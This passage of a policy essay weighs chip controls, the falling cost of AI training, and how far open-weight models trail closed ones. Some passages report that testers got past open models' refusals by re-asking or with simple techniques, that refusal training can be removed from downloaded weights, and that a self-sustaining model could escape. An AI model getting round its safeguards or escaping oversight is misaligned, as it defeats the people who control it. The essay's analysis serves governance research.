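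That exposure is a problem for every measure of this kind, because whoever the measure restrains has the hardware and plenty of time. A cloud company might not risk its business by tampering, but a government could assign a national laboratory to the task. Ansari therefore recommends aiming for chips that reveal tampering instead of chips that nobody can tamper with. This only helps if inspectors can later examine the chip, so it suits a treaty between states better than an export ban.

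Full on-chip controls would also take 18 months to four years to develop, according to an estimate Ansari cites, and it would be another four years before enough chips had them. A project that began now would finish between 2032 and 2034, by which time chipmaking may be less concentrated. The second stage could be shorter if sales keep growing at today's rate, since new chips would soon outnumber old ones.

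Foreign buyers may object too. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had a backdoor. Nvidia said it didn't. If American officials could switch off a chip remotely, other countries would have a good reason to buy from Huawei instead.

### How governments could lose the option

Barnett's *The Closing Window* sets out the controls governments would need if they one day decided that further AI development was too dangerous. No such regime exists yet. States would ban training runs above a compute threshold and move every sizeable group of AI chips into monitored data centres. Devices on the chips would check for forbidden training, and officials would track new chips from the factory to make sure they went only to approved sites. States would also restrict research that made training cheaper or let developers spread it across many locations. Each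 country would let others verify that it was complying.

People could still use existing models under this regime, as long as none was "catastrophically dangerous". Barnett uses that term for any model that could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build one that could, or be modified to do either. If such a model existed, governments would also have to monitor what people ran on much smaller groups of chips, which Barnett considers far harder than restricting training.

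Barnett lists, in four groups, fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to impose this regime, and judges how easily they could recover from each.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing track of hardware | – | Existing chips spread too widely; new production spreads to more factories | Someone defeats the monitoring |
| Compute thresholds stop working | Better algorithms; new methods, including longer inference | Training spread over many small sites; research restrictions fail | – |
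| Dangerous models exist | A developer trains one; someone releases one; one that can sustain itself gets loose | – | – |
| Politics stands in the way | – | Society depends on AI; world power shifts or war breaks out | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; threats of punishment lack credibility |

The five nearly irreversible losses are discoveries that nobody can unlearn and models that nobody can prove they have deleted. None involves chips, which governments could in principle find again if they were hidden, though doing so would be very damaging politically. Controlling chips matters in Barnett's plan because it could prevent those losses.

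The losses also worsen one another. Hidden chips matter more if better algorithms let their owners do more with them, and a model that could do AI research would undermine restrictions aimed at human researchers. Several of the changes make inspection more intrusive, so states are more likely to refuse it. Barnett doesn't think refusal is inevitable. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite their deep distrust of each other.

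The Supermicro smuggling case alone involved about 80,000 chips, within the range that Barnett gives for training a frontier model, although smugglers often sell chips in lots of a few hundred, which would be hard to assemble into one system. If China joined an agreement and wanted it to work, its officials could probably find many of the smuggled chips in the data centres of large Chinese companies. Smuggling therefore does more harm to an American embargo than it would to a treaty that both countries supported.

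Barnett recommends acting early because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and developers don't know what a new model can do until they have trained it. Governments might recognise a point of no return only after passing it. The first steps Barnett recommends are to find existing chips, keep production concentrated, develop better monitoring, make companies report what their models can do, and begin talks with China. None of these would halt AI development, and Barnett thinks their cost today would be relatively small.

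The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and Barnett doesn't put probabilities on them. The case for acting early is persuasive for steps that are easy and useful anyway, such as knowing where the chips are. It is weaker for restrictions on research, which would have significant drawbacks from the start. If nobody can identify the point of no return, it may already have passed. Barnett defines a dangerous model so broadly that some people would say one exists now.

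### The comparison with uranium

Many proposals for controlling chips borrow from the control of nuclear material. Ansari describes one that includes a secure-chip agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The precedent is encouraging because only nine states have nuclear weapons more than eighty years after the first test.

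The main obstacle to building a uranium bomb is enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5%, and weapons typically use about 90%. Engineers turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges. Each centrifuge removes only a little of the heavier uranium-238, so a useful plant needs hundreds or thousands of them. IAEA inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers and install cameras. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb.

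Chips resemble centrifuges in ways that help with control. Both are hard to make, and both have to work together in large numbers to produce anything dangerous. Inspectors can count them and investigate any that are missing. In some respects chips are even easier to control. About a dozen countries can enrich uranium, but only one company makes the EUV machines used to make advanced chips. A centrifuge plant can use modest amounts of power and fit under a mountain, as Iran's plant at Fordow did, whereas a frontier data centre is hard to hide. Enriched uranium lasts practically for ever, but chips become outdated within a few years, so an embargo on them grows more effective as the buyer's stock ages.

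The comparison with nuclear controls is weaker for civilian uses. Reactors use uranium that isn't enriched enough for a bomb, so a state can allow nuclear power and still forbid weapons-grade material. But the same AI chip can recommend films, design a drug or train a dangerous model. Inspectors can measure how enriched a sample is without learning much else about the plant, but to check what a chip is computing they may need access to a company's most valuable secrets. There are also far more chips, and far more businesses that want them.

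A more basic difference is that a trained model can be copied, whereas every bomb needs its own uranium. A country that steals a bomb's design still has to enrich uranium for it. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch company, but Pakistan needed years to build a working plant. By contrast, anyone with a trained model's weights can run it without repeating the training that the inspectors were watching for. The nuclear comparison therefore suits the training of new models much better than the use of existing ones.

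Inspectors can lose track even of uranium. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. But it still knew roughly how many bombs that uranium could make, because physics largely fixes the amount each bomb needs. Inspectors who lost track of 10,000 AI chips could not make a similar estimate of what the chips could do, because better algorithms would let whoever had them train a more capable model every year.

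## How fast a fixed level of ability gets cheaper

Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later Mosaic, a start-up, said it could match the model for a tenth of the price. By 2023 OpenAI had released GPT-4, which reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. In these figures, collected by Pilz and colleagues, the cost of a fixed level of ability fell about tenfold, while the cost of the best model rose about twentyfold.

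### Where the savings come from

Part of the saving comes from chips. The amount of computing a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, and newer AI chips add to that gain by using less precise numbers.

Better algorithms reduce how much computing a developer has to buy. Older language models processed text one word at a time, which left most of a large cluster idle. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current models, processes every word of a passage at once during training, so thousands of processors can share the work. A later design, mixture of experts, uses only part of the model for each word.

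Better data also reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. A developer can throw out duplicated or badly written text, or have an existing model write clear exercises, so that a new model learns as much from fewer tokens. Estimates of algorithmic progress usually include these gains because they are hard to separate from other improvements.

A company that learns to train last year's model for a quarter of the price usually spends the savings, and more, on a better model, because customers will pay for the best one and its competitors are also spending more to build it.

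### From a billion dollars to a million

Suppose a human-level system costs *C* dollars to train today and a small group has *B* dollars. Each year, better algorithms divide the computing needed by *a*, and better chips multiply the computing per dollar by *h*. After *t* years the system costs *C* / (*a* × *h*)^*t*. The group can afford it when this equals *B*, which happens after

*T* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*a* × *h*) years.

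Doubling every two years makes *h* about 1.4, while Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, puts it at about 1.3. With *h* = 1.35, a cost of $1 billion and a budget of $1 million, the wait depends on *a* as follows:

| Yearly gain from algorithms (*a*) | Years until $1 million is enough |
|---|---|
| 1 (no progress) | 23.0 |
| 3 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 2.7 |
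| 60 | 1.6 |

With cheaper chips alone, the wait would be 23 years, so nearly all the speed comes from better algorithms. Errors in the dollar figures matter much less, because the formula uses the logarithm of the costs. If the system really costs $10 billion, the wait grows by 1.6 years at *a* = 3 and by half a year at *a* = 60. Somebody with $1,000 waits exactly twice as long as the group with $1 million.

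The formula covers only the final training run, not salaries, failed experiments or the cost of running the model afterwards. It also assumes that the small group knows the new methods as soon as anyone does, which is often false.

### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

The low figure is better documented. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) took more than 200 results from language models released between 2012 and 2023 and fitted a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's errors to its size and training data. They found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, which makes *a* about 2.8. Their confidence range runs from five to fourteen months, which alone would put the wait in the example above anywhere between 3.5 and 7.7 years.

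The figure of 60 is the top of the range Barnett cites in *The Closing Window*. The estimates differ twentyfold because researchers use the same words for several different quantities.

Some studies measure a model's loss, which is its error in predicting text, and others measure what the model can do. The base models behind GPT-4o and o3, a later OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, had roughly the same loss. Yet *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149 on an index of capability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. An estimate of *a* based on loss would have missed most of that improvement.

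The measured efficiency gain also depends on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which mixture of experts saves only a tenth of the compute in a small training run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A large company would correctly report a fourfold gain, but a small group that adopted the same method would gain almost nothing. The formula should use the gain at the small group's scale, which may be well below what a frontier company measures.

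High estimates also tend to come from studies that compare the first model to reach a score with cheaper models that match it later. The later developers know that the score is possible, can aim for it, and can train on the first model's answers. Their savings depend on somebody having already paid for the expensive model.

Finally, the rate may have changed. Ho and colleagues used data that end before April 2024, and since that month Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests into one score, has risen almost twice as fast as in the two years before.

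An *a* of 3 is therefore probably too low for abilities that depend on reinforcement learning, and an *a* of 60 probably reflects much help from the leaders. For a small group that can use published methods and other people's models, a wait of two to five years seems a reasonable guess.

### The first to arrive and those who follow

Pilz and colleagues describe a performance effect, in which the largest developers reach new abilities first. This makes control easier at the start, because if dangerous abilities appear first in the most expensive models, a government can watch a few companies and get some warning. The warning may not come, though, because developers don't always discover what a model can do before they release it. Some dangerous models may also never be expensive. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, and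 Pilz and colleagues suggest that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

The access effect makes old abilities affordable to more people. Once hundreds of groups can afford to train a model with a given ability, watching the few largest developers is no longer enough to control it. The formula gives a rough estimate of when that will happen. Pilz and colleagues want the leading developers to use the time before then to tell governments what they have found and help build defences. A company with the best model can look for software flaws before weaker models find them, and it can run more copies of its model than an attacker can.

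Defence is harder in biology. Even an excellent protein model may not find a cure for a poison designed with a worse model, so the researchers suggest that governments may have to restrict the spread of abilities like this. The length of the wait matters a lot, because software companies can fix many flaws within 1.6 years, but a country that wanted new vaccine factories and stockpiles of protective equipment might need the full 4.9.

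### Does a lead lose its value?

Pilz and colleagues expect large developers to stay ahead unless performance approaches a ceiling. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that the largest developers' advantage will shrink even if their spending keeps growing exponentially. The "meek" models are those trained on a small, fixed budget.

The argument begins with a scaling law for the loss *L* of a model trained with *C* operations (not dollars, as in the formula above):

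*L* = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7.

The 1.7 is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly. The rest falls slowly as compute rises, and a developer needs almost 90 times as much compute to halve it.

Gundlach and colleagues then compare two developers who both start with $1,000. Algorithms (*a* = 2.8) and chips (*h* = 1.4) improve equally for both. The follower always spends $1,000, while the leader multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. The difference between their losses grows at first and then shrinks. Putting the paper's numbers into its equation gives these results:

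| Years since both spent $1,000 | Leader's yearly budget | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 (the peak) | $67,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 20 | $114 trillion | 0.01 |

The last budget is about as large as the world's yearly economic output, so no company could keep increasing its spending this fast. The argument still holds, because a leader that slowed its spending growth would lose its advantage even sooner.

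By the same equations, the follower's lag in years keeps growing, though each year of lag matters less. The follower in year 10 matches the leader of about five years earlier, and in year 20 it matches the leader of nearly ten years earlier. *Meek Models* therefore gives no reason to expect a fixed level of ability to spread faster than the cost formula predicts. The paper claims that being at the frontier will eventually bring little advantage.

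That depends on whether a small difference in loss means a small difference in ability. Gundlach and colleagues offer some evidence that it does from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which scores rise quickly as loss falls and then level off. They admit that two models may score similarly only because both have reached the limit of the exam. They also calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts better. Given the numbers in the table, the observer would need about 13 tokens at the peak and 220 after twenty years, which is still less than a page.

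Small differences in accuracy matter more on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a hundred-step task without a mistake 37% of the time, but at 98% per step it does so only 13% of the time. Gundlach and colleagues similarly find that large developers keep their advantage for longer on tasks that need several correct answers in a row. In a contest such as a lawsuit or a cyberattack, the stronger side can also look for whatever the weaker side handles badly.

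A more basic reason diminishing returns may not hold is that the scaling law describes models that learn to imitate a fixed body of human text, and there is a limit to how closely a model can match it. Reinforcement learning lets a model practise skills that nobody has written down. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their conclusion holds for models trained this way, and the best systems of 2026 rely heavily on this training.

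If the assumption of diminishing returns fails, the frontier stays valuable and whoever spends most keeps a real advantage. But the formula for *T* doesn't depend on that assumption, so any level the leader reaches today would still become cheap on the same schedule. A government could lose control of human-level systems in either case. The dispute is about whether the owners of the best systems would still have something much better.

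Gundlach and colleagues call the period of large advantage a "governance window", when rules can target a few developers and those developers can learn to handle powerful models safely. A small group can also gather power during this period. Oddly, they note, a careful developer might improve safety by spending faster, since it would have more time to study each system before everyone had one.

### Who can afford to invent

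The calculations so far leave out the work of finding new methods, which requires experiments that use chips. If only large companies can afford those experiments, a small group's progress depends on what those companies choose to share. A government that limits compute could also slow the progress that makes training cheaper.

Barnett tested this in the 2025 study by listing 36 innovations in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. All were used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models whose developers had described their methods in detail. For each innovation, Barnett used the original publication to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was.

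Many of the 36 innovations were cheap. The researchers who invented the transformer trained their models on a machine with eight chips, and all their published experiments took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which would cost $400 at the price Gundlach and colleagues use. Nine of the innovations needed almost no computing because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without training a whole model. Some of these still required a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

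Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible if governments had limited everyone's compute. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half, as would a limit on total operations equal to the training of GPT-2, a 2019 model. Barnett concludes that compute limits alone would not dramatically slow algorithmic progress, and that American export controls probably don't slow it in rival countries either.

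However, the same study found that among innovations that needed more than negligible computing, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold each year, much faster than chips got cheaper. If this continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s. The small group with $1 million could not afford that, although it is still 10 to 100 times less computing than a frontier training run used in 2025.

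Inventing a method also takes more compute than these figures show. Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out the failures and most of the later work to show that a method still works in a large model. A small group might invent something like mixture of experts and never learn that it becomes valuable at a scale the group doesn't have the compute to test. The sample also excludes everything that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google invented and kept to themselves, and all work on reinforcement learning. On the other hand, researchers with few chips would probably plan their experiments more carefully and look for methods that suit small budgets.

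Small groups can therefore still invent useful methods, but they probably depend on larger groups to learn which ones matter at scale. Meta and DeepSeek provided much of that knowledge by publishing, but frontier companies mostly don't publish.

### OpenAI's faster progress

In November 2026 OpenAI made an exception and published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, though not the methods behind it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) explains that the company wanted a shared measure for safety standards and accepted that competitors would understand its position better.

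METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed the data two days later. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. OpenAI measured all 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which was kept out of their training.

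A sevenfold faster fall in loss could still be consistent with *Meek Models*, even though a scaling law with diminishing returns predicts that loss will fall more and more slowly. The law describes how much a given increase in compute helps, and better algorithms count as extra compute. Under the law, loss could fall seven times faster if a year's progress went from being worth 1.5 times as much compute to about 17 times as much. OpenAI could have advanced quickly enough to outweigh the diminishing returns.

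A burst of that size may not last. The pseudonymous commentator gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research and unused computing power all at once. The earlier data fit this account. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss. It adds that the measurement may be flawed because the sample of held-out text is small and OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

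The faster fall hasn't shown up clearly in what the models can do, either. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indexes of capability show no matching break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use a longer answer. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning. The break is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved sharply in 2026, but putting a sevenfold increase into the cost formula would be a mistake.

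### Whether unpublished methods spread

Even a lasting improvement at OpenAI makes human-level systems cheaper for outsiders only if those outsiders learn how to reproduce it. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and data in detail in 2019 but said almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think such knowledge now spreads mainly when employees change companies, and otherwise through leaks or independent discovery.

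Reasoning models give one indication of how long competitors take to catch up with a new method. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which scores slightly higher on Epoch AI's index, and published its method. Other companies may have needed longer to get the full benefit. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in the second half of 2024, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. The writer asks whether Anthropic's speedup was the same improvement arriving a year later. If so, even one of the richest AI companies needed about a year to catch up with a method whose existence was public.

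The cost formula can include such a delay. If a small group always learns of new algorithms *d* years late, its wait becomes

*T* = (ln(*C*/*B*) + *d* × ln *a*) / ln(*a* × *h*).

If the leading companies keep their methods secret for one year, a small group's wait rises from 4.9 to 5.7 years at *a* = 3, and from 1.6 to 2.5 years at *a* = 60. The wait therefore grows by slightly less than the period of secrecy. To delay the group much longer, the companies would have to keep their methods secret permanently, in which case a group with no new algorithms would have to wait 23 years for cheaper chips. Permanent secrecy seems unlikely while researchers keep changing jobs and DeepSeek keeps publishing. A group can also skip the wait if somebody else trains the model and publishes its weights.

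## Downloadable models and how closely they follow the leaders

On November 4, 2026, Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. By one measure, it was as capable as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. People who downloaded it paid nothing for the training. How long a company keeps an ability to itself can therefore depend less on the cost of training than on how soon someone else gives away a similar model.

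### Counting the lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as each major open-weight model and when the open model's weights came out. The scores come from the Progress Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes to compare models from different years. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on December 1.

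After a release, the lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better model. By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177 days behind, although neither model had changed. Some studies count to the day of release and others to the day of measurement, so their figures can differ by weeks or months.

An open model can trail by only a few months and still be well below the best closed one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the example of Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's main index in June. That matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 already had 60. The lag measures how long a fixed level of ability stayed exclusive, while the difference in points is better evidence of whether the leader still has something better to sell.

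Two governments also tested GLM-5.2. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave it 70 short cybersecurity tasks and a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that the model did better on the short tasks. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, compared it with American models in several fields.

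| Measured by | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | General index | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Short cybersecurity tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | almost 7 months |

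The same model can be three months behind or seven, depending on the test. AISI gives less weight to the simulated attack because it has fewer tests of this kind and can't tell whether a model stalled from a lack of hacking skill or an inability to sustain a long task. Overall, AISI finds open models four to seven months behind, an improvement on the six to ten months it found through most of 2025.

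On Epoch AI's general index, the best open-weight models of early 2026 trailed the leading models by an average of about four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had measured a gap of three months, or 7 points, so the gap had widened slightly.

Mozilla used METR's data on task length to estimate that closed models lead open ones by 4.4 months. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and works out how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. In Mozilla's fit, that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lead lets them handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. In practice, the lead matters for tasks that take a person roughly eight to twelve hours, because open models can already do most shorter tasks and both kinds of model fail at longer ones.

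Epoch AI's cybersecurity index shows a longer lag. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They count back from October to get a lag of six to seven months, but GLM-5.3 was out by late August, which would make the lag about four months. They also warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

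### What the numbers can hide

Developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on the questions in a public test or on very similar ones. The people who run the WeirdML benchmark looked for signs of this in *how far behind are open models*, using results from nine public tests and eight with private questions. For each score level, they measured the time between the first closed model reaching it and the first open model doing so. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

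The larger figure may be somewhat too high. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and faulty set-ups at those companies can make a model do worse. Some closed developers have also had access to parts of supposedly private tests. Still, the difference between public and private test results is large enough to suggest that open-weight developers tune their models to public benchmarks more than their closed rivals do.

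The gap may be wider still in ordinary work. The WeirdML group calls this speculation, but there is a little evidence for it. Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own office, such as drafting research reports and building data tools. No model did them reliably well, but the open-weight models struggled even with clearly specified coding and data analysis, where the closed models were strongest. On Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, described in its *Open-weight models*, the open-weight models were about seven months behind.

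METR's tests are private too, which makes Mozilla's short lag surprising. A reader of the WeirdML study pointed out that the last Chinese model METR had tested by then was Kimi K2, in November 2025. Kimi K2 could handle tasks of about an hour, as could Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out more than eight months earlier. Mozilla describes its own calculation as simplified.

Tests also go out of date. Once every good model scores near the maximum, a test can no longer separate them, and an open model seems to have caught up. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* by comparing models within three periods, each with its own benchmarks: early scaling, reasoning, and agents that carry out long tasks. In their account, a closed developer jumps ahead at the start of each period, and the others work out how it was done. In each period, open models matched the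 first closed model in half the time it took in the period before. The trend is encouraging for open developers, but it covers only three periods, and matching a period's first model is easier than matching the latest one. The WeirdML group, which counts every score level, found that the gap had grown since January 2025.

All these figures leave out models that a company has built but not released. Raschka measures the lag from the day the public can use a closed model, although its developer may have had it for months. Anthropic's selected partners, for instance, were using Mythos Preview about two months before the public could buy Fable 5. A company's period of exclusive use is therefore longer than the published lag.

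Nobody can measure how long open models take to match a closed model until they have matched it. AISI warned in July that its result did not predict when open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that had made unusually large jumps in hacking ability. Fox had expected open models to take one to two years to match Mythos. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found similar abilities in GLM-5.3 five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They work for Anthropic, which has an interest in raising the alarm about a Chinese competitor, and Epoch AI's index puts GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview. Even allowing for both, Fox's estimate was too long.

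### A forecast of zero

On June 22, 2026, Jamie Dborin, founder of the AI company Doubleword, published a chart of how far downloadable models lag behind the leaders on Artificial Analysis's main index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the points reaches zero on December 3, 2026 (Dborin 2026, *Prediction*).

Dborin explained why the trend line for the lag between downloadable models and the leaders might be wrong. Across the 18 sets of scores Artificial Analysis had for the same models, the average lag was just under five months and showed almost no trend. Much of the improvement on the main index came from coding, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two. On most of the other tests, the lag had grown moderately.

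Raschka happened to measure the lag on the day of the forecast and got 93 days. The forecast was wrong, but it looked surprisingly good for a few weeks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot made available through its API in October, scored 55 on a newer version of the index Dborin had used. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that this beat three closed flagships that scored 53 each: Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Only Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, did better, with 58. The lag on this index was therefore only one or two months.

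Then OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models. By December 4, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The lag shrinks suddenly when an open model comes out and grows again afterwards, so a forecast for a single day depends heavily on who released a model that month.

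There is also reason to expect the lag to stop shrinking before it reaches zero. An open developer can follow faster by studying what the leaders did, but to close the gap completely it has to do something before they do. Interconnects expects open models to stay in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new kinds of work possible. Moonshot attributes K3's progress mainly to its own designs. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, sees K3.1 Pro, released after Anthropic's new defences against distillation, as a counterexample to the claim that Chinese models only copy. This counterexample is weak because K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, and Moonshot could have used exchanges it had collected before those defences.

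### Why nobody can take a model back

Within hours of a major release, people in many countries have copies of the weights on their own machines. The developer can ask Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, to delete the file, but the company has no record of what people did with their copies after downloading them. Those people can pass the file on through file-sharing networks that have no central server. Meta gave up trying to track down copies of the first Llama in 2023.

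Once a model has been downloaded, its developer loses the controls it would have over a rented one, including the ability to fix faults discovered later. The remaining safeguard is the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, which someone with the weights can often train away with little effort.

Users may be able to get past some downloadable models' safeguards with little effort. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past these refusals by asking again a few times. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

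Moonshot tried another approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, leaving out some of the dangerous ability. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company reduced the hacking data used in training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes Moonshot's account of how it measured and lowered the model's ability to write working exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. This should hold up better than a refusal, because restoring a skill takes suitable data and more training. But the model is still strong at programming, and a determined group could build on it. Outsiders could not check how much ability Moonshot had removed until it released the weights, and by then it could not withdraw them.

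The same permanence also attracts honest users. A company that runs its own copy of Qwen can't lose it overnight the way Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 in June. Alibaba can't raise the price of that copy or replace it with a version that behaves differently.

### Why companies give models away

Chinese start-ups have several reasons to publish their models' weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, explains that DeepSeek's success in January 2025 showed other start-ups how much attention an open release can attract, which helps them find investors and staff. These start-ups are also short of chips, and serving millions of customers takes chips away from training the next model. If a start-up such as Moonshot publishes its weights, hosting companies can serve the model on their own hardware.

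The Chinese government benefits too. Foreign companies build Chinese models into their products, and some may then buy Chinese cloud services. Cheap open models also put pressure on American companies to lower their prices, which appeals to officials who resent American chip controls.

American companies publish models for somewhat different reasons. Nvidia sells chips, and a free model gives people another reason to buy them. Amazon rents out computers, so it can probably earn money from people running Ergo even though the model is free. OpenAI and Google have also published models, but weaker ones than they sell. Both earn money from access to their best models, so publishing those would give away their main product.

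Success can lead a company to stop publishing its models' weights. Meta built its reputation in AI with Llama but withheld the weights of Muse Spark, its main model of April 2026, and Alibaba has withheld those of its largest Qwen models. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* argues that Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot have no chip business that would profit from free models, as Nvidia's does. Their leaders believe in openness, but they also have to pay for the next training run. Moonshot has published K3 but is trying to earn money from it by asking large hosts for a share of their revenue under the licence.

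### Whether Beijing will stop them

The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing their models. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", but in the same speech he called for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster takes this to mean that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two goals.

*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes meetings between China's Ministry of Commerce and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. They discussed restricting foreigners' access to the most advanced models, both closed and open, and treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence. At a meeting in May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system in which developers would only have to register basic open tools, more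 advanced ones would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay unpublished or inside China.

Webster doubts some people's prediction that the Communist Party will act once dissidents can use open models against it, because the Party already monitors the platforms on which dissidents would have to reach people, and the best models need expensive hardware. Cyberattacks on Chinese targets seem more likely to make the Party act, because an open model helps foreign hackers attack Chinese companies as easily as it helps Chinese hackers attack anyone else.

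In July, before Zhipu released GLM-5.3, ChinaTalk's writers estimated what would happen when a Chinese company built a model as good at hacking as Mythos. The main possibilities were a normal open release, a staged release that began with ministries and trusted companies, and a model that the state kept for itself. One writer gave the staged release 65%, another gave the staged and open releases 45% each, and a third leaned towards the state keeping the model, at 45%. If GLM-5.3 is close enough to Mythos to count, the open release happened within weeks and Beijing didn't stop it. Officials might still respond differently after a serious attack on a Chinese bank or power grid.

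### How few publishers are enough

The lag depends on the best open-weight model, whoever publishes it. On December 3 that was Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind. If no Chinese company had ever published a model, the best would have been Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind, and the lag would have been about three months longer. This assumes Amazon could have built Ergo without learning from Chinese models. The difference would have been larger three days earlier, before Amazon published Ergo.

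A ban on publishing models above a fixed level of ability, like the one Hendrycks and colleagues propose for virology, has to bind every developer who can reach that level, because a single developer who publishes such a model defeats it.

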